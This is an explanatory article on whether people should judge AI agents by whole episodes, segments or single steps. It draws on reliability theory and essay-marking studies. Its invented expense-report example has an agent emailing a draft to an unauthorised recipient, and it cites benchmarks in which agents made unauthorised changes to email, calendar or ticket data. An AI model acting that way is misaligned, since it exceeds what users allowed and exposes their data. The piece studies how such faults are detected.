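# Whole Episodes, Segments or Steps: At What Granularity Should People Judge AI Agents?

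## What it means to choose a unit of judgement

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as opening files, clicking buttons, querying databases or sending messages. It reads the result of each action before taking the next. Anyone evaluating an agent must decide how much of its work each judgement should cover. A judgement can cover the whole *episode*, which is the agent's attempt at the task from instruction to end; a *segment*, which is a run of consecutive steps that the rater treats as one unit; or a single *step*, which is one action together with what the agent saw and any reasoning it showed. The step-by-step record that the rater reads is called the *trajectory*.

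The choice matters in practice because episodes are long, and labelling every step takes enough time to need a justification. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected trajectories of agents working on 305 desktop-computer tasks. The average trajectory had 55 steps and the longest had 149. Annotators labelled every step and spent between 5 and 20 hours on each task.

### An expense report in sixty steps

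In an invented episode of about that length, an employee asks an agent to prepare and submit an expense report. The agent takes 60 steps, which a reviewer divides into six segments of ten. The agent copies a wrong exchange rate at step 23 and corrects it at step 31. At step 44 it emails a draft to someone who should not have it. The report it submits is correct.

Someone who judges only the outcome checks the submitted report against the receipts and passes it. The report contains no trace of the wrong rate or the email, so this judge cannot find either.

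A reviewer who judges segments gives six verdicts on the process, meaning how well the agent acted along the way. Steps 21 to 30 contain the wrong rate and no correction, so that segment fails. Steps 31 to 40 begin with the repair and pass. Steps 41 to 50 fail because of the email, and the other three segments pass. These verdicts depend partly on where the reviewer happened to divide the episode, because the boundary between steps 30 and 31 separates the mistake from its repair.

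A rater who judges single steps gives sixty verdicts and can identify the faults at steps 23 and 44. Unlike raters of segments or whole episodes, this rater must also decide whether step 26 was wrong, since the agent multiplied correctly but used the wrong rate. Judging each action on its own merits flags two steps, while judging whether the spreadsheet was right after each action flags nine (steps 23 to 30 and step 44). A bare list of flags also doesn't distinguish the fault that the agent undid from the email, which can't be unsent. The rule for combining the labels matters as much as the labels themselves, because with two flags the mean over the sixty labels is 97%, while a veto on privacy breaches gives a fail.

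Real runs can reach the right answer despite faulty steps. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for labelling agent records, reproduces a question-answering run that ended with the right name, the actor Bill McCutcheon, and whose only label was "correct". During the run, a coordinating agent twice sent out a question about American character actors that was too vague to be useful. A worker agent ran eight search cycles on it and returned Charlie Chaplin, then Marlon Brando. When later asked whether McCutcheon was an actor, another worker reasoned that he was a software engineer but answered yes.

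Real agents also take steps like step 44. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. A program compared every change the agent made with the changes the user had authorised. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% also contained an unauthorised change. Most of these runs involved deliberately ambiguous requests, where any change before a clarifying question counted as a violation. On the 156 tasks with clear requests, the figure was 4.1%, which is a closer comparison for the expense report. Every task contained a trap, so neither figure estimates how often this happens in an ordinary office.

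### Time and criteria

A judgement's *granularity in time* is how much of the episode it covers. Raters also choose a *granularity in criteria*, which is how many separate qualities they score. Holistic scoring gives one overall score, while analytic scoring gives a separate score for each quality. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) adopt the usual account of the trade-off from educational research, which is that holistic scoring is faster to apply but less informative.

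The length of the unit and the number of questions asked about it are independent choices. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) evaluates whole customer-service episodes on four axes: whether the agent completed the task, what that cost, how well it served the user, and whether it kept to policy and to the facts. For individual steps, one labelling scheme in *Annotrace* has a single question per step, whereas the *OSWorld-Pro* annotators answered four.

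| | One judgement | Several separate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole episode** | "Is the submitted expense report correct?" | Task completion, cost, service to the user and integrity, as in Cao and colleagues |
| **Single step** | "Was this step correct?", as in Huang and colleagues | Which subgoal the step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step advances it and whether it completes it, as in *OSWorld-Pro* by Wang and colleagues |

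Segments lie between the two rows, and raters can score them either way.

Essay marking has the longest experimental record on this kind of question, but its debate is mostly about the columns: whether a marker who has read the whole essay should give one mark or separate marks for qualities such as organisation and grammar. For agents, the open question is mostly about the rows, or how to divide the trajectory into stretches. A finding that separate marks for grammar and organisation made essay scores more reliable would therefore not show that separate marks for steps 1–10 and 11–20 do the same. Applying it to agents requires a further argument, for instance that random errors cancel when several judgements are averaged, whether those judgements cover different qualities or different stretches. That may well hold, but marks for grammar and organisation describe the same text, while marks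 for successive stretches describe different material, and the later stretches depend on the earlier ones, as step 26 depended on step 23.

### Where a segment begins and ends

Trajectories come almost already divided into steps. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking automated judges of agents, counts a single call to the model or to a tool as one step. The step's input is the trajectory so far, and its output is the message or tool result. But steps vary in size, and the desktop agents in *OSWorld-Pro* may put several clicks and keystrokes into one. Wang and colleagues suspect that this grouping is why the model Kimi K3 needed only 42 steps per task while it wrote more text than any other model they tested.

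Dividing an episode into segments requires a rule for where to cut. The simplest is a fixed length, such as every ten steps. It requires no understanding of the task, and two people who apply it will always make the same cuts. But a fixed cut can separate an action from the resulting observation, and *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) warns that an automated evaluator may then penalise the agent for a gap that the cut created. The paper's remedy is to look for a safe place to cut and to fall back on a maximum length if there is none.

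A second rule divides an episode by the subgoals of the task. The *OSWorld-Pro* guidelines define a subgoal as "a separately checkable milestone that contributes to the overall goal". Their example splits a small slide-presentation job into four: open the file, add a slide at the end, change its title, and save under a new name. A language model proposed each list, and people then corrected it until the subgoals did not overlap, covered the whole goal, and came in the order the work required. These segments differ in length. A completed subgoal took about 6 steps on average, while one that was attempted but turned out to be impossible took about 19.

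If the reviewer of the expense report had divided the episode by subgoal, "convert the currencies" might have run from step 21 to step 31. That segment would contain both the mistake and the repair, so it might pass. Dividing by subgoal handles the email worse. The email serves none of the milestones, so under the *OSWorld-Pro* rules the annotator would mark its target as "None". That sets feasibility, progress and completion to "No", the same labels a pointless click gets.

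When a user works alongside the agent, the user's messages can divide the work into segments. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides conversations with coding agents this way. Each segment starts with a request and ends when the agent declares the work finished, before the next message arrives. The paper describes each segment by 24 features, including misunderstood intent, insufficient testing and user frustration. This boundary is useful because the next message often contains a judgement, such as a correction or a demand to undo the work. It does not help with the expense report, because the employee wrote only once and all sixty steps therefore form one segment.

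### Reliability, validity and halo

Whatever the unit, a judgement is of little use if it depends on who happened to make it. *Inter-rater reliability* is how far different raters of the same work give the same result. The obvious measure, the share of cases on which two raters agree, misleads when faults are rare, because raters who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

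κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label the sixty steps and each flags two. Both flag step 44. The first also flags step 23. The second passes step 23 because the agent repaired the mistake, and flags step 52, where the agent rereads receipts it has already checked. They agree on 58 of 60 steps, or 0.967. If each had flagged two steps at random, they would both flag a given step with probability (2/60)² and both pass it with probability (58/60)², for an expected agreement of 0.936. So κ is (0.967 − 0.936) / (1 − 0.936), or about 0.48. If the second rater had flagged nothing, the two would still agree on 58 of 60 steps, but κ would be 0.

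*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a contrasting example from medicine. Two obstetricians agree on only 17 of 20 fetal heart traces (85%), yet their kappa is 0.69, because abnormal traces are common in that set and chance agreement is therefore much lower. The paper also describes a simpler measure, agreement on the positive cases alone. For the two raters of the expense report it is 0.5, because each flagged two steps and only one step was flagged by both. Kappa's dependence on how common faults are can mislead anyone who compares units. Faulty steps are usually rarer than failed episodes, so kappas for steps and for whole episodes start from different levels of chance agreement, and the lower kappa doesn't necessarily come from the more careless raters.

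A score needs to be valid as well as reliable. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score in a particular way for a particular use. A hundred raters could agree perfectly that the submitted expense report passes, without any of them learning of the email. Their pass would be good evidence that the report is right but poor evidence that the agent can be left alone with a mailbox.

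A construct is what a test is meant to measure, and *construct coverage* is how much of it the scores reflect. The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), a study of school testing, explains that a test can miss important aspects of its construct or measure things outside it. Judging an agent only by its outcome misses part of the construct if the construct includes discretion. Step labels can measure things outside the construct, for example if raters mark down harmless exploration by an agent that only has to get the answer right.

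Scoring separate criteria does not guarantee that everything important gets judged, because someone still has to choose and weight the criteria. Aich and colleagues examined expert-written scoring guides for agent tasks and found that 10 of 48 gave more weight to the less essential requirements. A language model playing a panel of personas decided which requirements were essential, so the count depends on how reliable those judgements are.

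The *halo effect* occurs when one impression of the work makes a rater's separate scores more alike than the work warrants. A rater who knows that the expense report came out right may approve step 44 without examining it closely. Another, appalled by the email, may also mark down the currency work. Scores that rise and fall together do not prove a halo effect, since some agents are good or bad at everything. But if the effect is present, sixty labels from one rater may contain far less information than sixty independent labels would.

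### What the judgement is for

People judge agents for at least four purposes: to accept or reject a piece of work, to find a fault, to compare agents, and to train an agent. A unit that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

An outcome judgement is enough to accept or reject the expense report as a document, provided that the judgement is correct. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) took a set of 165 web tasks and reviewed runs that an automatic checker had marked as failures. In each of four set-ups, they found between 9 and 14 tasks that the agent had completed, often with an answer in the wrong format. They did not review the runs marked as passes, so their correction could only raise the score.

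Accepting the agent's conduct requires checking more than the result. Cao and colleagues reject any run that broke policy, misstated facts or ignored what the user wanted, even if it succeeded. Between 27% and 78% of the successes recorded by a customer-service benchmark failed this test, depending on the model and the kind of task. A language model judged the runs, which is a reason to treat the exact range with care. Stopping the email would have required someone to judge step 44 before the agent carried it out, because a verdict on a finished episode, however thorough, comes too late.

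Finding a fault calls for a location. In failed runs, Gan and colleagues marked the first consequential error, the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the chance of finishing the task in the steps that remained. This is close to the *decisive step*, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure, but it looks forward from the error instead of back from the result. They also tracked progress. If a task has m subgoals, progress after step t is

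P(t) = (number of subgoals verified after step t) / m

and a fall in P means that the agent has undone something. These tools suit an agent that gets stuck. On the expense report they would find nothing amiss at step 44, because the email did not make the report any harder to finish and left P where it was.

One result per episode is often enough to compare agents, since the comparison rests on many episodes, but this depends on the criteria. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. A second score per episode distinguished the two models, although the scoring program had to inspect individual actions to compute it. Finer units help more when agents mostly fail, because an agent that stops at the first subgoal and one that stops at the ninth both get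 an outcome score of zero.

Training needs the most detailed judgements, because the developer wants to encourage some actions and discourage others. A reward for the correct expense report would reinforce step 44 along with every other step. Real use rarely provides a finer signal. In the coding conversations of *A Rubric-Supervised Critic*, only 6% of segments could be linked to a decision to accept or refuse the code, and all segments behind one decision received the same label. A more precise signal, the share of a segment's lines that survived into the accepted version, existed for 4%. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model label the 24 features on every segment, and trained a scoring model on those labels and the few known outcomes. Scoring models trained on success alone could overfit to the output of one agent model, while those that also learned the features worked across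 several.

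## What measurement theory predicts about many small judgements and one large one

The usual argument for many small judgements is that their errors cancel. A rater who is too harsh on one segment and too lenient on the next ends up with a fair average. How much the errors cancel depends on where they come from. Older test theory treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s, divides that error by source, so an evaluator can estimate how much each part shrinks when they add raters, tasks or segments.

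### Splitting the variance of a score

Suppose that several raters each score the same six segments of many episodes, so that segment 3 is always the currency conversion. The variance of all these scores, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, divides into seven parts:

σ²(score) = σ²(e) + σ²(s) + σ²(r) + σ²(es) + σ²(er) + σ²(sr) + σ²(esr)

| Part | What it would be for the expense report |
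|---|---|
| σ²(e), episode | Some runs are better than others |
| σ²(s), segment | Converting currencies is harder than opening files, whichever agent does it |
| σ²(r), rater | One rater is stricter than another about everything |
| σ²(es), episode × segment | This run is good overall but bad at currencies |
| σ²(er), episode × rater | One rater marks this run too low from start to finish, perhaps because its terse messages grate |
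| σ²(sr), segment × rater | One rater is strict about emails in every run |
| σ²(esr), residual | Everything else, including lapses of attention |

Someone who wants to rank episodes is after σ²(e). Differences in segment difficulty and rater strictness do no harm to a ranking if every episode gets the same segments and the same raters, since they move all the scores together. The parts that disturb it are the interactions involving e. With k segments and m raters who each score all of them, the error variance of an episode's average is

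σ²(error) = σ²(es)/k + σ²(er)/m + σ²(esr)/(km)

and reliability is the share of the variance in averages that reflects real differences:

reliability = σ²(true) / (σ²(true) + σ²(error))

The middle term of the error does not depend on k, so if a rater is biased against a run, asking that rater about more of its segments does not reduce the error from that bias.

Brennan's *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module from 1992, illustrates this with an invented writing test of three prompts and two raters. The variance between writers is 0.25, and the three error terms come to 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, for a reliability of 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. Doubling the prompts raises it to 0.82. The older Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts more. If one rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

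kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

and doubling a test with reliability 0.74 should therefore give 0.85. The formula overshoots because it shrinks all the error, including the raters' settled opinions of particular writers, which extra prompts leave untouched.

Two further choices change the reliability coefficient even when the ratings stay the same. If scores decide whether work passes a fixed mark, rater strictness and prompt difficulty also count as error, and the coefficient in Brennan's example drops from 0.74 to 0.68. If the three prompts are the only ones of interest, variation in a writer's performance between them becomes part of what the test measures, and the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88. The second case matters for agents. A rater who scores all six segments of an episode has no other segments to generalise to, so σ²(es) is not error in a verdict on *that episode*. It does count as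 error in a verdict on the agent, because the task was one of many the agent could have been given.

### Six segment ratings against one overall rating

Suppose an episode's true quality is the average over its six segments and has a variance of 1 across episodes. If a rater gives one rating to the whole episode with an error variance of 1, the reliability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. A rating of a single segment is noisier, with an error variance of 2, because it rests on less evidence. If the six errors are independent, their average has an error variance of 2/6, and reliability rises to 1/(1 + 2/6) = 0.75. The Spearman–Brown formula also gives 0.75 for six segment ratings that each have a reliability of ρ = 1/3.

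If one rater instead scores all six, and 1.2 of the error variance of 2 is common to all of that rater's scores for the episode, only the remaining 0.8 averages out. The error variance becomes 1.2 + 0.8/6 = 1.33 and reliability falls to 0.43, which is worse than the single overall rating. Cutting the episode more finely barely helps, because the 1.2 would remain even with an unlimited number of ratings from this person, keeping reliability below 0.46.

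| Who rates what | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, one overall rating | 1 | 0.50 |
| One rater, six segments, independent errors | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| One rater, six segments, 1.2 of the error shared | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| Six raters, one segment each | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Three raters, one overall rating each | 0.33 | 0.75 |

More generally, k segment ratings from one rater beat one overall rating when

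c + (1 − c)/k < W/S

where c is the shared fraction of the segment error, S is the error variance of a segment rating and W that of an overall rating. In the example W/S is one half, so c has to stay below 0.4. Everything turns on these two quantities. If a rater who reaches step 60 has forgotten step 10, an overall rating may be as noisy as a segment rating. W/S is then 1, and six segment ratings can't do worse than the overall one however much error they share.

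Giving each segment to a different rater restores 0.75, because six people's prejudices about the run average out just as their slips do. But the person who rates steps 41 to 50 has to know what the employee asked for and what the agent did in the first forty steps. If each rater reads everything up to the end of their own segment, the six read 10 + 20 + ... + 60 = 210 steps in total. Three raters who each read the whole episode and give one overall rating read 180 steps in total and also reach 0.75. Using separate segment raters saves labour only if a short summary can replace most of the earlier steps, and an error in that summary could then affect all the raters.

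An evaluator can't find shared error by checking whether one rater's segment scores agree with each other, which is what coefficients of internal consistency measure. A rater who dislikes a run throughout will give its segments very consistent scores. In the example with shared error of 1.2, if the segments of each episode are truly equal in quality, the coefficient would be 2.2/(2.2 + 0.8/6), or 0.94, even though the real reliability is 0.43.

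Automated judges can also make clustered errors that leave internal consistency almost unchanged. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 apply ten-item checklists to short science answers written so that the right verdicts were known. The model got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. The correct verdicts had an internal consistency of 0.523, which randomly scattered errors would have lowered to 0.470 on average. The model's errors instead clustered by question and within answers, and the coefficient was 0.522.

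Zhu also simulated a judge with that fixed error rate on sets of answers that varied more or less in quality, and internal consistency ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. True variance is in the numerator of every reliability ratio, so work of similar quality gives low reliability whoever rates it. If the episodes in the example came from agents of nearly equal skill and their true variance were 0.25, the single overall rating would have a reliability of 0.20 and the six independent segment ratings 0.43, even though the raters' errors would be no larger than before. Reliabilities from different sets of agents are therefore hard to compare unless the variances are also reported.

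### How much error one rater repeats

Studies of writing tests give a rough check on whether 60% shared error is realistic, because some had the same raters mark several pieces by each writer. In those studies, the person × rater variance is error that a rater repeats across a writer's pieces, and the residual is error that changes from piece to piece.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) analyses two human raters' overall marks for 30 learners of Mandarin, who each wrote two stories and two emails. In *Investigating the quality of a high-stakes EFL writing assessment procedure* (Sarı, 2024), ten raters marked two English essays by each of 16 students at a Turkish university. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) discusses a contrasting case from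 outside writing, a Californian science assessment with five practical tasks and three raters. The studies use different scales, so the variances in the table below can be compared only within a row. The last column shows the six-segment example recalculated with each study's shared fraction in place of the 60%.

| Scores | Between people | Person × task | Person × rater | Residual | Shared fraction | Reliability of six segment ratings by one rater |
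|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Song and colleagues | 0.286 | 0.093 | 0.059 | 0.068 | 46% | 0.47 |
| Emails, Song and colleagues | 0.504 | 0.297 | 0.054 | 0.088 | 38% | 0.51 |
| Essays, Sarı (overall marks) | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 13% | 0.64 |
| Science tasks, Brennan | 0.298 | 0.493 | 0.000 | 0.148 | 0% | 0.75 |

None of these reaches 60%, and only the Mandarin stories pass the break-even point of 40%. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015), raters watched videos of students at four practical stations, and the fraction was at most 10%. So the fall to 0.43 could happen, but it looks pessimistic on this evidence. The samples are small, though, and a shared fraction estimated from two raters and 30 students could easily be far off. A rater's marks for two separate essays are also less closely connected than marks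 for steps 31–40 and 41–50 of one run, given in one sitting by someone who remembers the first when giving the second. I would expect a larger shared fraction for the steps, which experiments on halo effects test more directly.

*Examining the Impact of Scoring Methods on the Institutional EFL Writing Assessment* (Han and Huang, 2017) studies something a little closer to repeated judgement of the same material. Ten raters marked 36 essays twice, three weeks apart, first with one overall mark and then with separate marks for five qualities. The raters' disagreement about particular essays included a variance of 0.45 that persisted across the two markings and 1.14 that did not, so 28% of it persisted. On those figures, one mark would rank the essays with a reliability of about 0.47. A second mark from the same person would raise that to 0.59, and a second mark from somebody else would raise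 it to 0.64. Most of the gain comes from adding a second mark, though having a different person give it adds a smaller but useful amount.

Adding a second rater can also reduce the work for the people being judged. To reach a reliability of 0.8, Song and colleagues needed four prompts of each type with one human rater but only two of each with two raters. Both plans take eight readings per student, but the second reduces the number of pieces each student writes from eight to four. For agents, a second rater could similarly reduce the number of episodes needed, which matters when each run is expensive.

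### Reading only part of an episode

The variances in the person × task column suggest that reading only a sample of an agent's steps to save time is risky. In the science assessment and in Sarı's essays, this variance is larger than the variance between people, so a student's result on one task was a poor guide to their result on the next. High agreement between raters can hide this problem. From the variances that Brennan reports, two raters marking the same science task would correlate at about 0.84, but one rater's mark on one task has a reliability of only 0.32 as a measure of the student's general level. Likewise, if two people agree about steps 21 to 30, their agreement doesn't show how well the agent did on steps 41 to 50.

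If one of six segments is bad and a rater reads two at random, the rater misses the bad one two times in three, because 10 of the 15 possible pairs leave it out. In the expense report, where the fixed cuts produce two bad segments, the rater misses both 40% of the time and misses the email two times in three.

Sampling single steps gives the same odds of missing the email, since 20 random steps out of 60 leave out step 44 two times in three. It is much better at catching a fault that lasts several steps. The wrong exchange rate affects steps 23 to 30, and 20 random steps would miss all eight only about 3% of the time. The rater would still have to recognise the rate as wrong from an isolated step, which may be hard.

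Sampling is less of a problem for ranking episodes. If all segments of an episode are equally good, the average of two segment ratings with independent errors has an error variance of 2/2 = 1 and a reliability of 0.50. If true quality varies within episodes with a variance of 1.5, rating only two of six segments adds (1.5/2) × (1 − 2/6) = 0.5 to the error variance, and reliability falls to 0.40. Sampling from many episodes also helps when comparing agents. If an agent spoils one segment in every episode, ten such samples, one from each of ten episodes, would all miss the spoiled segments less than 2% of the time. Random samples can therefore be used to compare agents over many runs, but they are a poor basis for concluding that any single run is free of faults.

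### A reliable average of the wrong quality

Six raters could agree closely about every segment and still miss what is wrong with an episode. Suppose an agent submits the expense report and then checks the totals. Both segments pass because the submission is correct in form and the check is thorough, but the check comes too late to be useful. Or suppose the agent converts the hotel bill at the rate on the day of payment and the flights at the monthly average, when either method is acceptable only if it is used throughout. An agent might also ask for access to one more folder in each segment, always for a plausible reason, and finish with access to everything. Order, consistency and cumulative effect are not properties of any single segment, so averaging more segment scores will not measure them.

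The cost of leaving them out can be put in numbers. If random errors are unrelated to the quality that matters, then

correlation of the score with that quality = correlation of the error-free score with it × √reliability

If the overall rating in the example measures the quality of the whole episode, though noisily, its correlation with that quality is √0.50, or 0.71. The average of the six independent segment ratings has a correlation of √0.75, or 0.87, with the true segment average. If that true average correlates with the quality of the whole at only 0.7, the average rating correlates with it at 0.87 × 0.7, or 0.61. The segment score is then more reliable than the overall rating but a worse guide to the quality of the whole. It becomes the better guide only when the true segment average correlates with the quality of the whole above about 0.82, and reliability studies of agent ratings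 don't measure that correlation.

Pursuing reliability alone can make a test worse. Brennan describes how a tester can raise reliability by making every task a slight variation on the others, which narrows what the test covers. Scoring only the segments of an agent's work that are easy to check would have the same effect.

Averaging repeated judgements from one rater likewise makes the score more stable but doesn't correct the rater's bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models marked 2,377 essays several times each. One or two marks from a model were enough for a self-consistency of at least 0.80, but models that correlated about equally well with human marks differed in strictness by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

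### Where agent trajectories break the assumptions

The 0.75 in the example assumes independent errors, but an agent's steps depend on one another. A rater who accepts the wrong exchange rate at step 23 will probably accept the seven steps that use it. This shared error comes from the material rather than the rater's temperament, and dividing the stretch into smaller units only repeats it. New raters won't always help either. If the trajectory doesn't show who was allowed to see the draft report, every rater may make the same wrong guess about step 44. An error common to all raters can't be distinguished from a real difference between episodes, so it goes into σ²(e) and *raises* the estimated reliability.

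Averages also work better for qualities that vary by degree than for rare, serious errors, which can be clear in one segment's score and still get lost in the mean. If the email lowers its segment's true score by 4 points, the drop stands out in that segment's own rating, where the error has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. In the average of the six segments, the drop shrinks to 0.67 and the standard deviation of the error is about 0.58, so the drop could be mistaken for noise.

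A reliability coefficient averages over episodes, most of which have no such fault, so it is a poor measure of how well raters judge the few that do. For a case with two ratings, Brennan gives the standard error of their mean as half the difference between them. An evaluator could use it to pick out the episodes that need a third rater, but if both raters overlooked the email and gave the same score, the standard error would be zero.

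The Spearman–Brown formula also assumes that the parts are interchangeable, with equal true variance and equal error. Segments cut by subgoal are not interchangeable, since the impossible subgoals in *OSWorld-Pro* took about three times as many steps as the completed ones. A plain mean therefore gives a step in a completed subgoal about three times the weight of a step in an impossible one. Weighting by length fixes that but gives a long, harmless search more weight than a one-step email. An evaluator can use measurement theory to calculate the reliability of either scheme, but the choice of weights depends on what the evaluator cares about. The error of a rating probably also changes with the length of the segment, and researchers in reward learning have tried to bound this relation.

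Finally, segments may not match from one episode to the next. Two agents given the same expense report can take different routes, and the third segment of one run may have no counterpart in the other. Brennan notes that raters tend to agree less on portfolios, where each student hands in different work, than on standard tasks. One reason is that the difficulty of the chosen work gets mixed up with the student's ability. An agent that happened to take an easy route would likewise get good segment scores for it. A common list of subgoals makes the segments comparable, provided that both agents attempted them.

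## Essay-marking experiments on one overall mark or several separate marks

Essay markers all read the same finished text, so they don't have the problem of mismatched segments. This makes essays convenient for studying the other choice, whether to give one overall mark or a separate mark for each quality. Researchers have run experiments on this question since the 1930s.

### Why testing programmes adopted a single mark

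Large testing programmes turned to holistic scoring because they wanted to test real writing but couldn't get markers to agree on it. In 1959 Paul Diederich of the Educational Testing Service in the US and two colleagues gave 300 student papers to 53 readers from several professions, without giving them any marking criteria. Every paper received at least five different grades, according to *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* (Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh, 2023). The average correlation between readers was 0.41 among English teachers and 0.22 among business executives.

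Multiple-choice tests did not have this problem, and for sixteen years the College Board's English Composition Test had no 20-minute essay. *The Measurement of Writing Ability* (1966), by Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman, did more than any other study to rehabilitate the essay. Each student wrote five essays, and five readers quickly judged each one on a three-level scale. According to *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019), the study showed that rapid overall marks were reliable and added information that multiple-choice questions missed. But the reliability came from 25 readings per student, far more than is practical in an ordinary examination.

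In a British experiment published in the same year, James Britton and colleagues had three markers give quick overall marks to 500 examination scripts. The pooled marks had a reliability of 0.77, higher than that of two examiners who used the usual detailed scheme. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two quick markers would have reached only about 0.69, so some of the advantage came from the third marker.

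Analytic scales persisted because writers can't learn what to improve from a single number. Even Stephen Wiseman, who ran an English county's school entrance examination on the pooled impressions of four markers, granted that analytic marking had obvious advantages for teaching. Diederich's team had sorted their readers' reactions into five factors (ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording), and in 1966 he expanded these into a scale for classroom teachers that became very popular. Analytic scales also suit people writing in a second language, whose skills may develop unevenly. *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types* (Carr, 2000) cites a study of 100 essays by advanced learners of English in which ratings of organisation and coherence barely correlated (0.08) with grammatical accuracy.

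### Which method is more reliable?

Researchers cite Sara Cushing Weigle's textbook *Assessing Writing* (2002), a standard reference, for opposite claims about whether one overall (holistic) mark or several separate (analytic) marks are more reliable. *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?* (Bannò, Vydana and colleagues, 2024) cites it for the claim that holistic scoring generally produces higher agreement, while *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education* (Schipolowski and Böhme, 2016) cites it for the claim that analytic scoring is more reliable. Weigle's summary table, which Liu reproduces in *Holistic Scoring Based on Analytic Features*, supports the second reading, describing the reliability of holistic scales as "lower than analytic, but still acceptable". Bannò and colleagues therefore seem to have reversed Weigle's claim, although some experiments do support theirs.

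According to Carr, Edward White, who brought holistic scoring to a large Californian university examination in 1973, held that one overall mark tends to be more reliable than several separate ones. The opposing argument is that each separate mark works like an extra test item, and longer tests are generally more reliable. Carr adds that it may be hard to write more than a few scales that raters can tell apart, which would limit the gain in reliability.

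Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, randomly assigned 24 teachers to grade the same four pupils in one of two ways. The pupils were 12 years old and had each written four short texts in English as a foreign language. Teachers in the analytic group graded the texts as they arrived during a semester, then used those grades to decide on an overall grade for each pupil. Teachers in the holistic group received all the texts at once and gave only overall grades. On average, two teachers gave the same overall grade 66% of the time in the analytic group (kappa 0.60) and 46% of the time in the holistic group (kappa 0.41).

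With four pupils, those percentages amount to about 2.6 and 1.8 matching grades out of four. The holistic group also had no earlier chance to get to know the assignments. The paper reports 91 pairs of teachers in the analytic group, but 13 teachers form only 78 pairs, so either the group size or the pair count is wrong. The result is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than random assignment would normally provide.

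Schipolowski and Böhme's study was much larger, with 1,365 German eighth-graders. One group of seven raters gave each text an overall mark on a five-level scale, while another group of seven answered 14 yes-or-no questions about features such as spelling, coherence and main content. Liu had twelve experienced raters mark 300 compositions from Taiwan. Each composition received two overall marks and two sets of marks for five qualities. The ten raters in Han and Huang's study marked the same 36 essays both ways.

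Bouwer and colleagues had 36 untrained university students mark letters of complaint by 34 primary-school pupils about a promotion on either sweets or collectable Smurfs. Eleven raters gave each letter an overall mark from 1 to 10, and thirteen filled in a checklist of 15 yes-or-no items. The other twelve compared each letter with five example letters, called benchmarks, placed at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 on a scale.

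The table gives the results for a single rater or a pair. The measures differ, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Measure | One overall mark | Separate marks, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jönsson and Balan | Kappa between two teachers | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Schipolowski and Böhme | Share of variance due to real differences between texts | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Han and Huang | The same, with rater strictness counted as error | 0.43 | 0.41 |
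| Liu | Correlation between two raters | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Bouwer and colleagues, sweets | Reliability of one rater, ignoring strictness | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Bouwer and colleagues, Smurfs | The same | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Separate marks did better in three rows of the table, and the overall mark did better in the other three. In the study by Bouwer and colleagues, the order of the methods reversed when the topic of the letter changed, and none of the differences between methods was statistically significant.

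### Why the results differ

Part of the dispute comes from comparing a single criterion with a sum. Schipolowski and Böhme present their results as contrary to Weigle because the median kappa for a single yes-or-no criterion was only 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the overall mark. Raters agreed so poorly about vocabulary that the researchers dropped it from later analyses. Yet the sum of all 14 criteria reached 0.73. The Spearman–Brown formula would predict 0.92 if the criteria all measured the same quality and the errors were independent. Either the criteria measured partly different things, or each rater's errors ran in the same direction across them, or both. A teacher who tells a pupil that the grammar is inadequate needs that one criterion to be reliable, whereas a ministry that compares regions can use the sum.

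The comparison also depends on the reliability coefficient, since only some coefficients count differences in raters' strictness as error. In Han and Huang's data, these differences made up 18% of the variance in overall marks and 10% in the combined separate marks. But raters disagreed less about which essays were better when they gave overall marks. If only the ranking matters, the reported variances imply a reliability of 0.52 for one rater's overall mark and 0.45 for the combined marks. If strictness also counts as error, the two are almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.41.

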